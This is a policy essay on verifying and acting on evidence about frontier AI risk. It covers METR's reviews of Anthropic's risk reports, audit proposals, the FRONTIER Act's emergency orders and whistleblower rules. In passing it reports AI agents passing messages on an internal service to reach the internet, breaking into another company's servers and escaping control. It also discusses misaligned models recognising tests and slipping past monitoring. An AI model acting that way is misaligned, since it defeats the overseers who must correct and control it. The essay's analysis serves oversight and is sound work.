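Counting chips is useful because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, while running it takes only a few. But better methods keep reducing the number needed for training. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would therefore take about 1,100 in two years at the low rate, or about three at the high rate. A register of large data centres would stay useful for years in the first case but be nearly useless in the second.

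A register costs little, so this uncertainty is a good reason to start one soon. Most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, and President Biden's 2023 order required owners of very large clusters to report them. Officials would have to guard the register, because saboteurs could use it to find the data centres.

Reports on capabilities would be harder to use. Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can say which result would mark a point of no return, so officials could see a trend without knowing when to act on it. There is still a reason to collect these reports early, because officials cannot go back later for evidence that nobody kept.

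The argument is weaker for Barnett's more burdensome measures. Limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers would burden universities and start-ups now to preserve an option that governments may never use. Reporting does not have that problem and would be worthwhile even for officials who think a halt would be a mistake.

### What one state can check about another

When rivals exchange evidence, each has to judge whether the other is telling the truth. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, whereas the weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

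| Claim by another state | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Where its large data centres are | Satellite images, power supplies, chip sales records | That it has left out no smuggled chips or military sites |
| How much computing it used to train a model | An upper limit, from the number of chips | How it divided the computing between uses |
| What an open-weight model can do | Most of it, by running tests | What the developer's own tests found |
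| What an unreleased model can do | Very little without access | Almost all of it |
| That it had no serious incidents | Complaints from victims abroad | What happened inside its developers |
| That it deleted a dangerous model | Nothing reliable | That no copy survives |

The upper limit on a site's computing leaves open many possible uses. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and used at 40% of capacity, can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Those operations could go to one very large training run, 31 runs at the European threshold, or a service answering customers' questions. Anthropic has shown that a model can lead the field with less than 10^26 operations, about a third of what this site could perform in 90 days. A rival could tell from a good satellite photograph that the site was able to train such a model, but not whether it had.

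Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their internal models can do. Locations are the better starting point, because each side can compare the other's list with its own satellite images and catch an obvious omission. Each side would at first have to take the other's updates on unreleased models on trust, but could check some of them later. If Beijing reported in March that a new model could break into a certain kind of network, and the developer published the weights in June, American testers could then test the claim themselves.

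## Checking whether the evidence can be trusted

Officials reading a developer's report, like a state reading a rival's, get most of their evidence from the party they are assessing. Independent verification, in which a body outside the developer's control examines its claims, reduces how much they have to take on trust. How much it helps depends on which claims the outside body examines and what the developer lets it see.

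### What a checker can test

A checker can ask whether a report describes its evidence accurately, whether the tests were good, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the firm did what it promised. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows why these questions need separate answers. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model.

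METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 20 people, an error that would move the result by five percentage points. The survey was also a weak test because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic's argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field, as did the lack of public reports of it doing so. An official who read only METR's verdict would have missed that Anthropic had not shown the conclusion to be true. METR published its original review beside an updated one that covers Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommends the original.

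| Question | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Is the report accurate? | The raw results behind each figure |
| Were the tests good? | The test materials, and the model itself to rerun some of them |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The unredacted argument, and any evidence the developer left out |
| Did the firm keep its promises? | Internal records and interviews with staff, over a period of time |

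Promises are the hardest to check from documents. If a developer promises that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights, a written policy shows only that the rule exists. The checker needs to read access logs to see whether staff followed the rule, and talk to them to learn whether they share passwords to get round it.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Four of them carry most of the weight:

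- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will do little harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain situations.

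Anthropic offers four strands of evidence that it has not missed misalignment in its models: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It rates missed misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each strand, and "very unlikely" when the strands are combined. Combining them this way is sound if the strands would fail for different reasons. Suppose a badly misaligned model would get past each of three checks 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, it gets past all three 2.7% of the time. If it gets past them all in the same way, by recognising that it is in a test, the figure is still 30%. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

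Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but had little way to check whether the evidence was accurate.

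Their best guess was that Anthropic was correct and the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. Agreement on this basis does not last long, because each more capable model weakens it. By November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that was much more capable than any it sold.

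Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more damaging. Suppose an official initially puts the chance of high risk at 10%, and the developer's process reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the process would catch a high risk 90% of the time, the official's estimate should fall to about 1% after a "low" result. If it would catch a high risk only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%, so the official would learn little even from a long and careful report.

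The public version left out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the omissions made this safeguard look better than it was. Some of the examples may have been useful to an attacker, but Anthropic could have said publicly that it had left out examples that made its monitoring look weaker.

A similar gap appeared in the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of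 1.97. The public sentence was accurate but gave most readers the wrong impression, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### How the terms of access changed

METR did these reviews on different terms, and the terms affected what the public could learn.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research acceleration assessment, 5 November | Resident team, announced 15 October |
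|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and documents, surveys and interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact anything non-public | No veto; can redact within narrow categories |
| What happened | No redactions; minor changes of wording | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR has yet to publish under these terms |

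Anthropic had the most power over the first review but used it least. It had less power over the second, but METR had seen far more sensitive information. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they cannot check.

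Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the material and share reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The kinds of information that can be redacted include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

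Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a METR pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An outside body that assesses several developers can notice when one lacks a precaution the others take, which none of them could easily learn alone.

### The 2026 proposal for auditing

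These arrangements developed one contract at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more systematic approach. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check, with deep access to non-public information, of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The paper's 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company, all of which could gain work from such a system.

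An audit would cover four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, because harm can come from poor security or a bad internal decision even when a model tests well.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the proposal sets four AI Assurance Levels:

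- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes in risks across the company.
- **Levels 3 and 4** take still less for granted. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

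Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. By these definitions, METR's misalignment review looks like level 1 at best, and its research acceleration assessment is closer to level 2. Neither could have ruled out that Anthropic was hiding something.

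At the higher levels, auditors would need to see inside models and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal also suggests using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. That could save a lot of time, but an auditor who relied on the developer's own model would be trusting the system under audit. Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

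One of the proposal's best ideas is that each audit should state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that a conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, METR agreed that misalignment risk was low. If it had made that agreement conditional on Anthropic not training a substantially more capable model, the agreement would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic trained one.

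The plan depends on having standards to audit against, and AI has few. An auditor can confirm that a company ran twelve tests, but without a standard no one knows whether twelve was enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want a body to oversee the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

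Another concern is that if audits stay voluntary, careful firms will pay for them while careless ones save the money and make the same claims to customers. Government purchasers and insurers could offset this disadvantage by demanding audits. But a developer that is confident of its revenue may not need government contracts or insurance, so the incentive is probably weakest for the largest firms.

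### Compliance audits and licensed verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of check. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, large developers would have to undergo an independent compliance audit every year and publish a redacted report. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

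A compliance auditor mainly checks whether the firm followed the rules, including its own safety framework. If the framework requires a test before each release, the auditor looks for the test. A firm with an undemanding framework can pass easily, although the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how undemanding it could be. The audit report also goes to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. The summary's wording suggests that they receive the redacted version, even though a full one exists.

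The IVO has the harder job of continuously assessing whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted materials and records at any time, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. This is much closer than anything in California's law to the auditing that Brundage and colleagues have in mind, and the developer could not end the IVO's access when it disliked a finding.

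The weak part of the bill is its standard, which requires safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, and its developer forecasts $50 billion in benefits. On a simple reading, the safeguards are adequate, although few people would accept that risk to a power grid. The developer and its customers also receive most of the benefits, while bystanders bear much of the risk. An IVO would spend much of its time arguing about economic growth forecasts, on which it has no special expertise. A maximum tolerable probability for each type of harm would be easier to audit, though Congress would have to choose the number.

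### Who pays and who chooses

A developer that hires its own verifier can usually choose one it expects to get along with. There may also be only a handful of very large developers, which would make a verifier more dependent on each one. A verifier with three clients paying $20 million each would lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. It can keep the contract without lying, by narrowing the scope of a test or describing a serious problem as an area for improvement.

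Good evidence on this comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

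AI audits are harder to recheck than chimney measurements, and there are few qualified auditors to assign, but the payment and assignment rules would transfer quite well. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign each developer a qualified IVO for a fixed term, perhaps three years. Representative Trahan's revised text of November 2026 addresses how evaluators are assigned. The July text relied more on licensing and on a yearly Government Accountability Office report to Congress, which could document whether IVOs remain independent of the industry but could not prevent their capture.

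Letting an official assign verifiers creates a different danger. An administration in dispute with a developer could send it a hostile verifier, or send a friendly one to a favoured rival. Selecting verifiers at random from a list of qualified organisations would guard against both.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that firms cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Auditors can also have social ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would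 generally have to step aside. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.

The point about authority is right. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it looks weaker, since METR has published a miscounted answer, a rejected argument and a judgement of "far from adequate". Social closeness may do more harm by leaving everyone with the same blind spots. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face, which is unlikely to share all of Anthropic's assumptions because OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

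### Scoring firms from the outside

Researchers without special access can compare what companies promise with what they disclose. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that companies had made at the White House into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

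A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of those 11 companies may protect their weights well without saying so publicly, while others may have almost no protection, and readers can't tell which from the score. An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. If eight commitments were weighted equally, a company that scored 90% on seven and zero on weight security would still average 79%, even though its weights might be easy to steal.

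Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%, so firms could improve a lot by copying one another. However, the scores measure the quality of the written policy and not whether the company follows it, so a company could raise its score in a week by rewriting the document, or keep a high score while ignoring it.

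The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which the institute updated in July 2026, relies more on judgement. A panel of independent experts reads public evidence and companies' survey answers and gives letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. Experts can consider things a rubric would miss, but another panel might grade differently, and a company that answers the survey has an advantage over one that doesn't.

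All these scores reward disclosure, which is useful because it gives outsiders something to check, but they are a poor guide to which company is safest. None of them would have revealed that OpenAI's agents were passing messages on an internal service in May 2026.

### Employees who report problems

Some OpenAI staff did notice those messages. Auditors see what they ask for, and an employee may know what an auditor should ask, or that a manager removed a bad result before the auditor arrived. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful for exposing deliberate concealment, which current audits cannot rule out.

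California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

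The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover a contractor, and it might not cover an engineer who maintained a shared internal service and noticed that agents were using it to reach the internet. The list of recipients for protected disclosures also leaves out independent evaluators, so an Anthropic employee who told METR's resident team about a hidden test result would be relying mainly on the company's encouragement to speak freely. California could fix both problems by covering everyone who works on or around a frontier model and adding licensed or accredited auditors to the list.

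In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors and former staff, but most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where it will do little to protect their jobs. Rep. Trahan's office does not mention whistleblower protection in its summary of the July bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people nationwide who report AI security flaws or violations. Congress could add those protections to the FRONTIER Act, because an IVO entitled to see every record still needs someone to tell it which records exist.

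## Turning evidence into decisions

An outside verifier can find that a model is dangerous, but someone with authority still has to decide what to do about it. Officials have five main responses. From mildest to most forceful, they can ask for more tests, require a fix, limit who may use the model, delay its release, or suspend or recall it.

### Matching the response to the evidence

More forceful responses cost developers and customers more, so officials should have better evidence before using them. The following standards seem reasonable.

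| Response | What should be enough | Who should have to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | A gap in a report, or a result that nobody can explain | The official only has to give a reason |
| A fix | A specific weakness that a second tester has reproduced | The official shows the weakness; the developer shows that the fix works |
| Limited access | A dangerous ability, and doubt about the safeguards | The developer shows that wider access is safe |
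| Delayed release | A plausible route to serious harm that more time could close or rule out | The developer, until a fixed date; after that, the government |
| Suspension or recall | Tested evidence of a real chance of very serious harm | The government, which may act first in an emergency but must then justify itself quickly |

The strength of evidence is different from the probability of harm. A rumour that a model will probably cause a disaster justifies little more than asking questions. A careful test, repeated by a second laboratory, that shows a 1% chance of thousands of deaths could justify a suspension. If officials had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they could almost never act in time.

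Before launch, the developer should bear more of the burden of proof, because it holds nearly all the evidence and few customers depend on the model yet. After launch, hospitals and businesses may have built their work around the model, so the government should have to justify withdrawing it. Open-weight models need a stricter rule before release because nobody can recall them afterwards.

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act provides for the two mildest responses. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to check a finding or after an incident. When a licensed verifier recommends fixes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The bill does not plainly require the developer to make the fixes, but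 the Under Secretary might be able to require them through the rules on corrective action that the bill calls for.

Under the bill, officials can limit access or delay a release only through an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. If a danger is serious but not imminent, they can ask for more tests but must then rely on the developer to respond well.

### A 30-day delay in numbers

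The figures in this example are invented. A developer is ready to launch a model that might help attackers shut down a payments network, which would cause $50 billion in damage. Delaying the launch by 30 days would cost the developer and its customers $200 million but give the developer time to remove the danger completely.

| Assumed probability of harm | Expected harm from releasing now | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
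|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $200 million | Delay |

The decision depends on the probability of a catastrophe, since doubling the cost of delay or halving the damage would not change either answer. The two choices have the same expected cost at a probability of 0.4%, and evaluators cannot reliably determine with present tests whether the probability is above or below a threshold around that level.

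The case for a delay also depends on the developer being able to use the time well. If 30 days of work removed only a third of the danger, a delay would prevent $167 million in expected harm even at the higher probability, which is less than it would cost. An official who orders a delay should therefore be able to say what the developer will do during it.

Now suppose officials think the two probabilities are equally likely. Releasing at once has an expected cost of $275 million, and a full delay costs $200 million. A five-day test that showed which probability was right would cost about $33 million in lost time. Officials could then allow the release or continue the delay depending on the result, and the average cost would fall to about $142 million. Real tests are much less conclusive, but this is why asking for more evidence is often the best first step.

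Comparing average losses also treats one enormous loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total. A government could reasonably pay more than a disaster's expected cost to avoid it if the country would struggle to recover.

### What Washington did without a law

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to notify a single company that it needs an export licence. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that people could get past the models' safeguards. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Officials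 had lifted the controls by 1 July.

The government had some evidence of a safety problem and acted only briefly, but it relied on a law meant for trade. Export law does not require officials to find that a catastrophe is likely or to state what the developer must fix, and it largely exempts their decisions from ordinary court review. A weakness in safeguards would usually justify a fix or limited access, but American customers lost the models too.

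OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. O'Brien reported at the time that the company was restricting new models to customers the administration had approved. This restriction was milder than a shutdown and may well have been sensible for a model with strong hacking skills. But when a government makes a request instead of issuing an order, the developer has no order to appeal and the public gets no written finding.

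These requests can amount to a licensing system, although Executive Order 14409 rejects one. Since June, a developer that refuses a request has had reason to fear an export letter. Earlier drafts of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release instead of 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the unpublished federal framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

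### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a fixed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could stop public access to a model's hacking tools but leave the rest of the product available.

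A licensed verifier that finds such a risk at a very large developer must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The table shows how long each step could take if the bill were law and a verifier reached its finding on 1 March 2027.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Thursday 4 March | Last day to refer it to the Secretary |
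| Friday 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| Monday 15 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| Wednesday 14 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on 15 March |
| Monday 19 April | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
| Sunday 18 July | A final order issued on 19 April lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

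The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and each renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed.

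At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. An officer chosen by the Secretary can preside. The developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., only after a final order, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. The judge then decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a fairly lenient test. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

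A Secretary could therefore stop a launch for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the decision before a judge. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts and requires that Congress receive a copy of each order within three days. But 45 days is a long time in this industry, and an administration might use the delay against a developer with which it is in dispute. Requiring a judge's approval to keep an order in force beyond about ten days would make abuse much harder and still let the government act at once.

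The trigger is also defined more loosely than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The definition is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk may qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. For example, a model with a material chance of helping with a biological attack three years from now arguably presents a risk today. A court might require more urgency because of the word "imminent", but Congress should settle the question itself.

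Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over 45 days. Anyone who wilfully violates one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the suspended model into a new one.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The bill's text applies this limit to the President too. A letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it relied in substantial part on that ground. Officials could still cite another reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival state, so the clause would limit improvised shutdowns but not prevent all of them.

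### Europe and the other American proposals

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can fine a developer that ignores a request.

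Article 93 of the EU AI Act oddly sets a higher standard of evidence for requesting measures against a systemic risk than for restricting or recalling a model. The Commission can request such measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably require much more than that for a restriction or recall, because EU law requires proportionality. The article also lets the AI Office talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding, which is likely to be the usual outcome.

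| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce; a court only after a final order | Bill |
| Senate draft | A model that officials judge unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | No published text |
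| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | The federal government, with due process | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Draft under revision |

The Senate draft would go beyond emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 11 September that negotiators wanted a duty of care, obliging developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain releases, though senators had not agreed how much power it would have or who would run the safety tests. Officials could enforce a duty of care before a danger became imminent, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives them little to enforce until then.

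Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November. Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their plan would let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so it is too early to say how the emergency power would work.

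Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., before it could halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

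Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were angry and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The company has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government had used against it four months earlier, but those events also support its case for involving a judge. American judges can grant temporary orders within hours, so the main difficulty is proving that a catastrophe is imminent when the developer holds most of the evidence. Congress could keep the judge but require the government to show only a serious risk, and deny the benefit of the doubt to a developer that withheld evidence.

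Relying on private evaluators adds another weakness. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that a private market for evaluations does not yet exist, and recommends that government do them at first and always keep the authority to act. This is sensible because an evaluator that misses a danger won't make the report that starts the process.

These powers are of little use if the developer cannot carry out an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether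 anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. A yearly drill would test it and show which hospitals and utilities need a replacement system ready.

### Will firms test and report less?

Giving officials more power to act on evidence also gives developers more reason not to produce it. A demanding test may give a firm a reason to suspend its own product, which an easy test will not. Disclosing incidents carries a similar risk. Other developers have probably noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic faced formal questions from the European Commission after publishing their agents' break-ins.

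A developer could be strongly tempted to hide a problem that it must report. In an invented example, the developer expects reporting to lead to a suspension costing $300 million. If it hides the problem for a year and is caught, the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million. But if the chance of getting caught is only 10%, the expected penalty is $36.5 million, so hiding the problem looks far cheaper than reporting it.

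Congress could raise the penalty, but at that rate of detection it would have to exceed $3 billion. Better detection would help, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers and give verifiers full access. Officials can also lower the cost of reporting honestly. If a prompt report usually led to a $30 million fix instead of a suspension, the developer would do better to report, even if the penalty and the chance of detection stayed the same. Officials could not promise to avoid a suspension when the danger was urgent, but they could promise not to fine a firm for what it reported honestly.

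The FRONTIER Act limits who can see incident reports and forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in public transparency reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban does not cover incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, which are probably the documents a firm would most want to soften. General federal law already forbids lying to officials, but Congress should extend the bill's ban to both kinds of document.

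Another protection is to keep the office that receives reports separate from those that impose penalties. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary receives reports, the Secretary issues orders, and the Attorney General sues. But the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official before issuing an order, so a developer would see little separation between the two. A separate reporting office could share information that other officials needed to stop an imminent danger, and the law could bar those officials from using it to seek fines.

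Weak consequences have not made companies fully candid either. In September, when almost no American law penalised a firm for hiding an escaped model, ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about such incidents with unreleased models. These groups campaign for stricter rules and their letter gave no details, but OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June show how much information can stay inside a company.

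Protecting honest reports does little about firms that avoid testing, because they have nothing to report. The best remedy is to require developers to show, before launch, that their model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards work. A developer that skips the test then only delays its own product.
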